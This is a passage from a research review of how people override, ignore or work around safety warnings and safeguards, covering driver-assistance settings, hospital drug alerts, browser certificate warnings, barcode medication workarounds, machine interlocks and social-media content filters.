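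Mazda's cars are some evidence that the switch is not the whole explanation. Lane systems were on in about 99% of the Mazdas with a button that turned them off until the driver pressed it again, and in all of the Mazdas where drivers had to use the menu to make a lasting change. But the menu cars also had a button that turned the system off for a single trip, and the researchers recorded only the lasting setting, so they would have counted an owner who pressed the button on every trip as someone who kept the system on.

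A steering correction can help prevent a crash even if the driver would rather not have it, as long as it stays on. A warning depends more on the driver's cooperation, so leaving it on against their wishes may only teach them to ignore it.

### Speed warnings and factory settings

Cox and colleagues also checked systems that warn drivers when they exceed the speed limit. Visual warnings, such as an icon that flashes or turns red, were on in 70% of 1,214 vehicles (71% in IIHS's announcement). Of the 763 vehicles that could also sound an alert, 14% had the sound on.

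Factory settings, rather than a preference for lights over sounds, probably explain part of the gap. According to the manual for one 2017 Mazda model, the car displayed the speed limit by default but left the warning off, and the researchers found 77% of the Mazdas set this way. All but 19 of the cars with an audible option were Mazdas or Volvos. The other 19 were Hyundais or Kias, and 16 of them had the sound on. The 14% figure therefore mostly describes Mazdas and Volvos, and at least one of those two manufacturers seems to have delivered cars with the warning off.

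The 70% figure is also weak evidence that drivers approve of the icon, because a small icon is easy to overlook. Audible alerts do reduce speeding, so the icon is probably less effective than the sound, even though drivers leave it on more often.

Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *ISA in the USA?*, asked 1,802 American drivers about this technology, known as intelligent speed assistance. More than 60% said a warning would be acceptable or they would keep it on. About half said the same of an accelerator pedal that pushes back or a device that limits the car's speed. The respondents were judging a description, which may help explain why their answers differ from the 14% in the dealerships. Their answers also depended heavily on when the system would step in. Only a quarter to a third would accept it at 1–2 mph over the limit, while most would accept it at 10 mph over. The Mazda and Honda manuals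 that Cox and colleagues checked listed a default threshold of zero, so some people may have approved of a lenient system in the survey and then encountered a strict one in their own car.

### Drivers who say they switch it off

European surveys give a less favourable picture of lane keeping than the American count. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 truck drivers said they turned lane keeping off, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. 53% of the drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions annoying or distracting.

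The survey's 56% and the American dealerships' 87% can both be right, because the survey asked about a habit and the dealership researchers recorded a setting at one moment. A driver who turns lane keeping off for roadworks and back on afterwards could count towards both figures. Trucks also fill more of the lane than cars do, so they probably set off more warnings.

ETSC, a European road safety organisation, blames a lack of training, since 32% of the drivers had received no briefing on how the systems worked. That may be right, but the article does not report whether trained drivers switched the systems off less often.

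Car drivers also distinguish between systems. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025), a study for the international motoring federation FIA, used almost 13,500 survey responses from across Europe. It found that 30.7% of drivers switched off lane keeping, compared with 12.8% for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Drivers also trusted lane keeping less and were especially dissatisfied with it on country roads and in bad weather, where the researchers expected it to prevent the most harm.

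### Cars that misread the speed limit

A driver might switch off a speed warning because it can get the limit wrong. In 2026 Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicles for British insurers, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and compared the limits they displayed with the real ones. European rules require a system to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that all three cars passed, but did much worse when Thatcham counted how many changes of limit they got right.

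| Car | Correct over the distance driven | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a long motorway journey adds many miles in which the system is correct but few changes of limit. The BMW was wrong after 9.7% of changes but for only 1.6% of the distance, so its errors lasted, on average, about a sixth of the usual distance between changes. The official measure, like the 98% accuracy of the imaginary safeguard in the false-alarm example, includes long periods when the system was correct and the user had no reason to notice it.

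Thatcham's figures are not false-alarm rates, however. A car that displays too low a limit may warn a driver who is obeying the law, but one that displays too high a limit lets the driver speed without a warning. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. Drivers can recognise those errors at once, so they may damage trust more than plausible mistakes would. They can also be dangerous if the car's cruise control responds by braking or accelerating sharply.

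Yousif Al-Ani, the engineer who leads Thatcham's driver-assistance work, told Auto Express that such errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". Thatcham tested cars, not drivers, so its results cannot confirm this. But the explanation is plausible, because drivers in a simulator experiment cited by Cox and colleagues found a lane warning more agreeable when it gave fewer false alarms.

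Dealership counts could not show how many drivers in Europe turn off speed assistance, because the system there has to come back on each time the car is started. A researcher who started a car in the service bay would find the system on even if the owner turned it off at the beginning of every journey. Researchers would need a record of each time drivers pressed the switch.

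## Usage records and workplace studies of overrides and workarounds

Unlike the dealership counts, the logs of hospital prescribing systems and web browsers record every warning and what the user did next. Researchers have also checked overrides against patients' charts, timed the clicks and interviewed doctors to find out whether people read the warnings and were right to dismiss them. Workarounds are harder to study because the software often records them as normal use, so researchers have followed nurses on their rounds and asked safety experts what they see in factories.

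### Which overrides were mistakes

At outpatient practices in the Boston area, software produced 157,483 alerts on about two million drug orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%), and they overrode kidney alerts as often as allergy alerts. Reviewers checked 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate.

That average combines very different rates for different types of alert. If the checked sample was typical, about 69% of all kidney alerts ended in an override that the reviewers thought wrong (78.0% × 88%), compared with 6% of allergy alerts (77.4% × 8%). Prescribers were most likely to override alerts that suggested switching to a drug on the approved list (85.0%), a change that often has more to do with cost than safety.

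Healthcare Dive reported a similar pattern among inpatients at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds. Staff overrode almost three-quarters of alerts, and 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. Again, most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of kidney alerts were inappropriate.

Even the prescribers who override the most alerts may be right more often than not. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. They judged 68.2% appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. But in 34 of the other 158 overrides, the drug combination put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction.

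### Alert fatigue: habit or judgement?

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for two things, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call overload and desensitisation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Overloaded doctors get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, while desensitised doctors have seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it. The remedy for overload is fewer useless alerts, but desensitisation might require retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

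Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received over 1.2 million reminders about vaccinations, screening and similar care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour the overload explanation, although the study compared different clinicians and did not experimentally change the number of reminders they received.

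Doctors at other hospitals have also become less responsive to alerts over time. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes a hospital where overrides increased over 18 months, with larger increases among doctors who received more alerts. Either explanation could account for this pattern.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that overrides are habitual. A Singapore hospital had introduced an alert asking doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since a catheter left in too long can cause infection. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months it appeared 66,049 times, and doctors dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in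 under one. The average response took 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + *α* × (*d* − old score)

Here *d* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. With *α* at 0.1, one dismissal raises the score from 0 to 0.1, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 64–81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

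This shows that past dismissals predict future ones, but it doesn't show that habit causes them. The average patient set off more than 30 alerts, so a doctor who had decided a patient needed the catheter could keep dismissing the alert for the same good reason, and the habit score would rise each time. The speed of the clicks is better evidence of habit, because the alert was meant to make doctors reconsider the catheter, and nobody can do that in under a second.

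Some records show that doctors override alerts selectively. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department where doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Senior doctors overrode 55.9% of alerts, and residents overrode 64.2%. Doctors clicking purely by reflex would not have overridden a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients, unless those alerts also looked different.

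By contrast, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode allergy alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as they did overall (98.9%) in 2023. The software prompted them for a reason each time, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". But doctors told the researchers informally that they often expected the alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. The same habit may explain why the Philadelphia clinicians who had to give a reason heeded no more alerts than those who did not.

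Interviews suggest that dismissing an alert can start as a judgement and become a habit. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Many said they had read an alert properly the first time, decided it was irrelevant, and from then on recognised it by its title or layout. They often did not feel fatigued by alerts they handled this way, and thought they were being efficient. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to return to the old pattern.

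Doctors seem to combine judgement and habit by deciding early on whether a type of alert is useful and then responding to it automatically. This saves time and does little harm when nearly every alert of that type is useless, as with the Boston allergy alerts. It is dangerous when the initial decision is wrong, as it seems to have been for the kidney alerts, or when the rare important alert looks like all the others.

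### Removing useless alerts

Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded, so doctors had often already decided whether the patient could take it.

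Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure is safer, because a patient may develop an allergy after taking a drug for the first time. Even that figure depends on the assumption that patients who received a drug tolerated it.

If the hospital had removed every alert for a drug the patient had already received, 30,135 alerts would have remained, and doctors overrode 98.8% of those too. Apart from the time saved, the main benefit of removing alerts would depend on doctors paying more attention once alerts became rarer. Ancker and colleagues found some reason to expect this, and they cite earlier research in which override rates fell after hospitals removed irrelevant alerts.

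Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of the overrides. One was a notice to doctors that nobody had verified the drugs a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors shared the job of verifying the drugs, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened the drug list before the pharmacist had finished.

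Another alert, for suicide risk, appeared whenever a patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis of depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Staff overrode it 98% of the time. A third alert, about isolating infectious patients, started appearing much more often around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The software hadn't changed, but the new mask policy had apparently made the alert a nuisance.

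The Mayo Clinic could not simply delete the alerts with consistently high numbers of overrides, because four of the eight existed to meet regulatory requirements, such as documenting blood transfusions. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation, since the institution needs the alert more than the nurse who has to deal with it. An alternative to deletion is to sort alerts into tiers by importance and interrupt people only for the top tier. At the clinic, 92.7% of alert events were already passive or did not appear on screen, and the 1,500 alerts were the ones it had chosen to make interruptive.

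### Clicking through browser warnings

Web browsers warn people about sites that spread malware, steal passwords, or have faulty certificates. In laboratory studies, most people ignored certificate warnings. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used anonymised records of more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings to report what people did on their own computers. Users could override all of these warnings.

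| Warning | Clicks needed to override | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malicious software and password theft | 1 | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malicious software and password theft | 2 | About a quarter |
| Firefox, faulty certificate | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, faulty certificate | 1 | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were more willing to override certificate warnings than the other kinds. This was sensible, because the list of malicious sites contained hardly any mistakes, while many certificate warnings came from harmless errors by a site's owner.

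Effort does not fully explain how often people overrode warnings. Firefox's certificate warning took the most clicks to override, yet people overrode it more often than either browser's warnings about malicious sites. Part of the gap between the two browsers' override rates for certificate warnings also came from how overrides were counted. Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who used the same badly configured site every day would add one override to Firefox's total but dozens to Chrome's.

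A fifth of those who overrode Firefox's certificate warning first changed the default setting that would have made the exception permanent, which suggests they were thinking about the decision. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, found that Chrome users consistently heeded warnings about malicious software on sites they had not visited before, but were less predictable about sites they knew. A site's past record is reasonable evidence of its safety, but it can mislead people when criminals have just broken into a site they trust.

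Google then tried to get more people to heed Chrome's certificate warning. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports a test of six designs across 130,754 warnings. One design copied Firefox's warning, and the results suggested that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the two browsers in how often people heeded the warnings.

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a redesign of a browser's security warning. They lowered the text's reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh, and replaced the technical terms with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In a field test reported in Felt's slides, people heeded 30.9%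 of the old warnings, 32.1% of warnings with new text but no visual emphasis on the safe choice, and 58.3% of warnings with the full redesign. After Google released the new version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

People followed the new warning without understanding it much better. In short surveys with 7,537 responses, comprehension was low for every browser's text, including the new one. In earlier interviews, some people thought they could ignore a certificate warning on a bank's site because banks have good security. But a bank is unlikely to make a careless mistake with its certificate, so a warning there is more likely to indicate an attack.

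The redesign therefore changed behaviour more than it improved judgement. It presumably turned people away from harmless sites as well as dangerous ones, and the share of warnings heeded does not show the proportion of each. In 2009, Herley could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone, but Felt and colleagues list later cases in which such warnings appeared during apparent attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on users of Google and GitHub in China.

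### A barcode on the door frame

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a drug's packet and the patient's wristband as a last check before giving the drug. The software compares the barcodes with the doctor's order and sounds an alarm if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff at all five, sat in on meetings, and analysed a month of override records from four. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded giving and 4.2% of the patient checks.

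Few of these overrides were disagreements with the software. For about 77% of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, and for another 16%, the barcode was missing or damaged. Some packets had a sticker covering the barcode that reminded staff to scan it. Of the patient overrides, 60% involved a missing or unreadable wristband, which patients had sometimes chewed or soaked, and 22% involved flat batteries or other equipment failures. These are the nurses' own explanations, and some may have entered "would not scan" because it was easy, but the researchers also saw many broken scanners and torn labels.

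A small inconvenience can lead nurses to bypass the barcode scan that confirms a patient's identity. The computer sits on a cart that is too big for the patient's room or has to stay plugged in, so the nurse leaves it in the corridor. The patient is asleep, and the wristband may be under the blankets. To save time, somebody prints spare copies of the patients' barcodes and attaches them to the cart, the door frame or a ring on the nurse's belt. The nurse scans the drug and then a copy of the barcode. The software finds that the two match and records that the nurse has checked the patient's identity, even though the nurse hasn't scanned the wristband.

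The software has now confirmed only that the drug matches a sticker. No alarm will sound if the nurse walks to the wrong bed. If the nurse picks the wrong sticker from a ring of them, the alarm may sound for a correct dose, and staff learn to distrust alarms. The log is also misleading, like the false entries in the Yale review, because it shows a perfect scan, which is not counted in the 10.3%.

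The researchers found none of the workarounds malicious, and some helped the patient, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan. The system still did a lot of good. In a later year at the four hospitals, staff apparently responded to 23,828 alarms by changing the drug or patient instead of overriding the alarm, nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, watched nurses in Dutch hospitals give drugs 5,793 times. The nurses used workarounds in 66% of cases, most often by not scanning at all. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about three times as high with a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% interval 2.49 to 3.78).

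Workarounds may not have caused all of the difference. Of the errors, 78% were doses the patient never received, and only 8% were drugs no doctor had ordered. Skipping a scan could easily lead to the wrong drug, but it is less obvious why it would lead to a missed dose. A rushed nurse might both skip scans and miss doses. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a further analysis of the same observations, found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning. That suggests working conditions contributed substantially to the difference, though van der Veen and colleagues' adjustments may have removed some of their effect.

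The problem has persisted despite better equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, still lists missing barcodes, poor network connections and procedures that do not fit the way nurses work. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, reviewed 62 studies of hospital software other than barcode systems and found a similar mix of causes. Some workarounds avoided steps the software forced on staff, while others arose because staff did not know how to use the software, did not trust its data, or were copying a colleague. Fixing only the awkward steps may therefore leave some workarounds in place.

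### Machines that run with the guard open

Many factory machines have interlocks that stop them when someone opens a guard. Workers bypass these for some of the same reasons that nurses copy barcodes, although the person at risk is usually the worker. This suggests that people have reasons to work around safeguards other than someone else bearing the harm.

DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's accident insurers, describes a study that consulted about 1,000 safety experts. They estimated that workers or firms had tampered with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or some of the time. The researchers also recorded more than 200 cases in detail between 2003 and 2005. In some, the machine's supplier had explained how to defeat the guard and provided the tools.

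The 37% figure is an estimate by experts who spend their time on unsafe workplaces and may therefore overestimate how common they are. The great majority of the machines in the detailed cases were recent models with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European safety rules, so old equipment can't be the main explanation. The cases don't show whether newer machines are more prone to tampering, because that would require knowing what share of all machines were recent.

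*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, examined computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal behind a closed door. Workers most often defeated the interlocks when setting up a job, testing a new program, clearing away metal shavings or smoothing rough edges. A worker testing a program wants to see the cutting tool closely, and one clearing shavings has to reach inside. Both managers and workers regarded defeating the interlock as normal. The sample was small, and HSE warns that the results may not apply to the whole industry.

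Under ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks, designers should consider people's incentives to defeat them. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* turns this into a checklist of 72 possible incentives, such as "Using safeguards is time-consuming." For each activity on a machine, the assessor marks which incentives apply and whether each has a slight or significant effect. The tool then rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

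Safety staff at four companies tried a method for rating how likely workers were to bypass machine guards, and the results depended heavily on the activity. For a conveyor enclosure with an interlock key, the probability of bypassing was high for clearing a jam but only moderate for weekly cleaning and preventive maintenance. At another company, it was low for a worker who only had to watch a machine from outside, because the guard was not in the way. Nobody checked these predictions against how often workers actually bypassed the guards, but designers can use them to identify the task that needs attention before anyone gets hurt.

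The checklist also suggests a remedy other than a stronger lock. A machine can have a setup mode in which it runs with the guard open, but only at perhaps a quarter of its normal speed and only while the worker holds down a switch. Like the pneumonia exception in the Philadelphia trial, this mode allows an exception for one specific need. It is too slow to help a worker who wants to speed up production.

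### Workarounds that nobody sees

In both hospitals and factories, workarounds probably cluster where a safeguard blocks necessary work, such as giving a drug with a torn label or clearing a jam. But the research methods also make this finding more likely, because people are more willing to tell a researcher about a broken scanner than about their own laziness, and more willing to show a workaround they can justify. The same problem affects research on content filters, whose users may have more to hide.

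The nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study knew they were being watched as they used the scanners, and probably followed the rules more closely as a result. The study may also have missed some workarounds because the hospital had come to treat them as good practice. German accident statistics for 1998 to 2004 include more than 400,000 accidents on machines that seemed to be working properly, but do not show how many involved a bypassed safety guard.

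The Dutch researchers disguised the purpose of their observations so that staff would be less likely to change their behavior. They saw workarounds in about two-thirds of cases, while the American logs showed overrides for only about a tenth of drugs. The hospitals and definitions differed, so the gap does not measure how much the logs missed. But an override log alone would not show workarounds such as scanning a barcode on a door frame.

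## Surveys, interviews and platform data on content filters

Social networks, schools and parents use filters to stop people from posting or seeing certain material. These filters often misinterpret language. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from opening accounts because its software found an obscene word in the town's name. Programmers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

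### How a filter blocks harmless text

The simplest filters look for banned strings of letters. Matching only whole words would have prevented them from blocking the town name "Scunthorpe", which contains an obscenity, but it doesn't help when a word is offensive in one sentence and harmless in another. A ban on "breast" would also block a question about breast cancer. On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community (a "subreddit") and can set a program called AutoModerator to remove any post that contains certain keywords. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues warn in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) that this risks removing posts unfairly and driving users away.

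Large platforms also use classifiers, which learn from examples and give each post a score. If the score is a good estimate of the probability *s* that the post breaks a rule, rearranging the earlier condition for heeding a stop gives a sensible threshold. With *H* as the harm from letting a bad post through and *C* as the harm from blocking a harmless one, the filter should block a post when

*s* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

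If a bad post does nine times as much harm as a wrongful block, the filter should block every post it rates as more than 10% likely to be bad. About nine in ten of the posts just above that line will be harmless. So a filter can block a lot of harmless posts even when it works as its designers intended.

*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) measured this trade-off in filters of the kind that American schools and libraries used. At their least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites. At their most restrictive, they blocked 91% of pornographic sites and 24% of health sites. Those products are long out of date, but today's filters still need a threshold for what to block.

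People whose posts are removed often can't tell what triggered the filter. A classifier's score depends on the whole post, so no single word may be responsible, and the reason may not be in the post at all. For *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million Reddit removal notices from 2021 to 2025. About half concerned the account, for example its being too new or having received too few upvotes. Rewording the post would not help in those cases, but the user might not know that unless the notice gave the real reason.

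Platforms also keep some rules secret so that people can't game them. The digital rights group EFF objects that content moderation is the only major field in which people accept the argument "if I told you how it worked, it would stop working". That seems a little unfair, since spam filters and fraud checks depend on secrecy too. But EFF is right that secrecy hurts honest users who would follow the rules if they knew them.

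### What people think happened

When people don't know why a post vanished, they come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation about their theories and their attempts to get decisions reversed. West found that moderation had effects well beyond freedom of expression, and argued that platforms should use it to educate people instead of punishing them.

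Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, contacted Reddit users within hours of a removal and analysed 907 responses. Only 24% agreed that the removal was fair, 60% disagreed, and 73% had not expected it. In their written answers, 37% said they did not understand why their post had been removed, and some blamed politically biased moderators. One wrote that they had been "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions", although nobody had told them about the removal or the reason for it.

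Forty-two percent of respondents did not know about the removal until they received the survey invitation. Reddit did not automatically notify people, and a removed post still appeared on its author's own profile. This is close to silent substitution, because authors thought their posts were public when nobody else could see them. Respondents who had already noticed the removal were more likely to call it fair, possibly because moderators had told many of them about it, or because people who expect a removal are more likely to check.

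Among people who had noticed that a community had rules, those who read them before posting were less likely to think the removal of their post was fair. Someone who has tried to comply has more reason to feel wronged than someone who hasn't, although Jhaver and colleagues found the result surprising. People who had spent longer on a post also reacted worse to its removal. Those who found the rules clear, however, were more likely to accept the decision and to say they would post again.

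Silent moderation also makes people suspect it where it hasn't happened. Reddit sometimes "shadowbans" users, hiding everything they post without telling them. One subreddit has a bot that tells people whether they have been shadowbanned, so researchers can check their suspicions. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) examined people who wrongly believed that Reddit had shadowbanned them. In 10.6% of cases, they suspected it because they noticed that a post had been removed, and in 6.2% because they noticed that a comment had been removed.

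Such beliefs are usually impossible to check on other platforms. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes research in which many users who believed a platform had suppressed their posts felt frustrated and thought badly of it. In University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher reports that the TikTok users most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups, but that there are no public statistics on the company's moderation. Their fears may be well founded, since a classifier can easily mistake someone's account of being called a slur for use of the slur. Suzor, West and colleagues argue that platforms should release detailed large-scale data as well as explaining individual decisions. From a single explanation, a user can learn which rule applied to a post, but not whether the platform applies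 that rule more often to people like them.

### Whether explanations change behaviour

In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair, and somewhat more likely to say they would post again. To find out what people did, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* Users who received explanations had lower odds of a later removal, and explanations from humans worked no better than those from bots.

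According to the University of Florida, Qiu and a coauthor followed about 10,000 users across 40 subreddits. They found fewer violations and more upvotes after a removal, particularly when it came with an explanation. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. A removed post is usually worse than its author's other posts, so the next one is likely to be better even if the author has learned nothing. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using data from ChangeMyView, a debating community. Some users kept commenting after breaking a rule but before the offending comment was deleted, so the researchers could separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of having written a bad comment. Deletion reduced rule-breaking straight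 afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

Another weakness of the research on explanations is that moderators choose whom to explain things to. They may take more trouble to explain a rule to a newcomer who forgot a question mark than to someone who posts insults for fun, and the newcomer would probably have done better in future even without the explanation.

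Zhou and colleagues compared removal notices from bots, from moderators' personal accounts and from shared "modteam" accounts. They estimated how likely each user was to post much less afterwards (self-censorship), to keep having posts removed (resistance), or to do neither (compliance). On average, users were 7.2 percentage points less likely to self-censor after a notice from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 4.5 points more likely to comply. Notices from shared accounts caused the most self-censorship. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, which fits the earlier finding that forceful advice provoked more reactance when a robot behaved like a person.

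However, the bots handled easier cases. Account problems made up 55% of their notices but only 15% of those from moderators' personal accounts, and someone whose account is too new only has to wait. The bots still had an advantage within each type of violation, and it was largest for harmful or illegal posts. But these types are broad, and moderators may step in personally when a case is unusually bad.

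Longer messages from moderators were associated with more resistance, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal posts as for account problems. Messages that explained causes were associated with less resistance, so the problem seems to be length or a lecturing tone rather than giving reasons. Logically argued messages were also associated with less resistance when the problem was a formatting mistake, which is easy to correct. However, moderators may write longer messages to users who have already caused trouble, so the length may not be what causes the resistance.

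The best evidence comes from an experiment that told people about problems with their posts before they submitted them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 people who began writing posts in 33 subreddits to one of two groups. One group used ordinary Reddit. For the other, the site checked drafts against the community's rules. If it found a problem, such as a missing question mark in a community for questions, it could show a message or prevent posting until the writer fixed the problem, which this report calls an interlock.

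People in the second group submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts. Some writers evidently corrected their drafts, while others gave up, and the experiment found no increase in later participation in the community. The subreddits had volunteered, and a program could check the rules by matching text. A rule such as "Be kind" would be much harder to enforce this way. Telling a scammer exactly which phrase had triggered the block would also be riskier.

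### The right to appeal

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that tested several designs for appealing moderation decisions. None of the designs made a decision seem fairer than having no appeal at all, and none improved people's sense of control or their view of the system as accountable or trustworthy.

The appeals that participants wrote suggest why. People disputed the decision, but they also objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation, and to the whole aim of moderating content. Reviewing one post again can't settle these broader objections. Appeals are still useful because they can correct a wrong decision, whether or not they make anyone feel better about the system.

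In interviews, people who have used real appeals also describe poor experiences. Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTubers for *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn’t engage in a genuine conversation*, which takes its title from their complaint about stock replies. Carolina Are, in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, describes the barriers that activists, sex educators and others faced when they tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals. An automated appeal is especially unlikely to correct an error if the second program makes the same mistakes as the first.

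*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required people to use their real names. A dispute over a name is easier to settle than one over whether a joke was meant kindly, because a document can prove that a name is real.

Appeals also take up moderators' time, and many come from abusive people. In a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members, people in the treatment group had to provide extra information before a moderator would read their appeal. Moderators saw only 30% of that group's initial appeals, and less than 10% of the toxic ones, yet they granted roughly as many as in the control group. The extra step seems to have put off mostly people with weak cases. The phone call in the Philadelphia drug trial put off people with strong cases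 too, but someone whose post was removed wants it back and has time to fill in a form.

### Coded words

People can also avoid a filter by changing how they spell blocked words. Around 2012, Instagram began to block searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the community using these tags had switched to altered spellings, which grew more complex over time. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community's posts did.

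The data can't establish the further claim in that announcement's headline, that banning words "makes it worse". The people who learned new spellings were probably the most committed members, and may already have been the most unwell. The study also couldn't count people who looked for a banned tag, found nothing and gave up. Altered spellings may have had a social purpose too. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* that these spellings became more frequent over time, and point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

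Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to organisations that could help. This would replace the block with something closer to a warning. It might reach people who would go elsewhere if blocked, but it would also make the material easier for newcomers to find than a block would.

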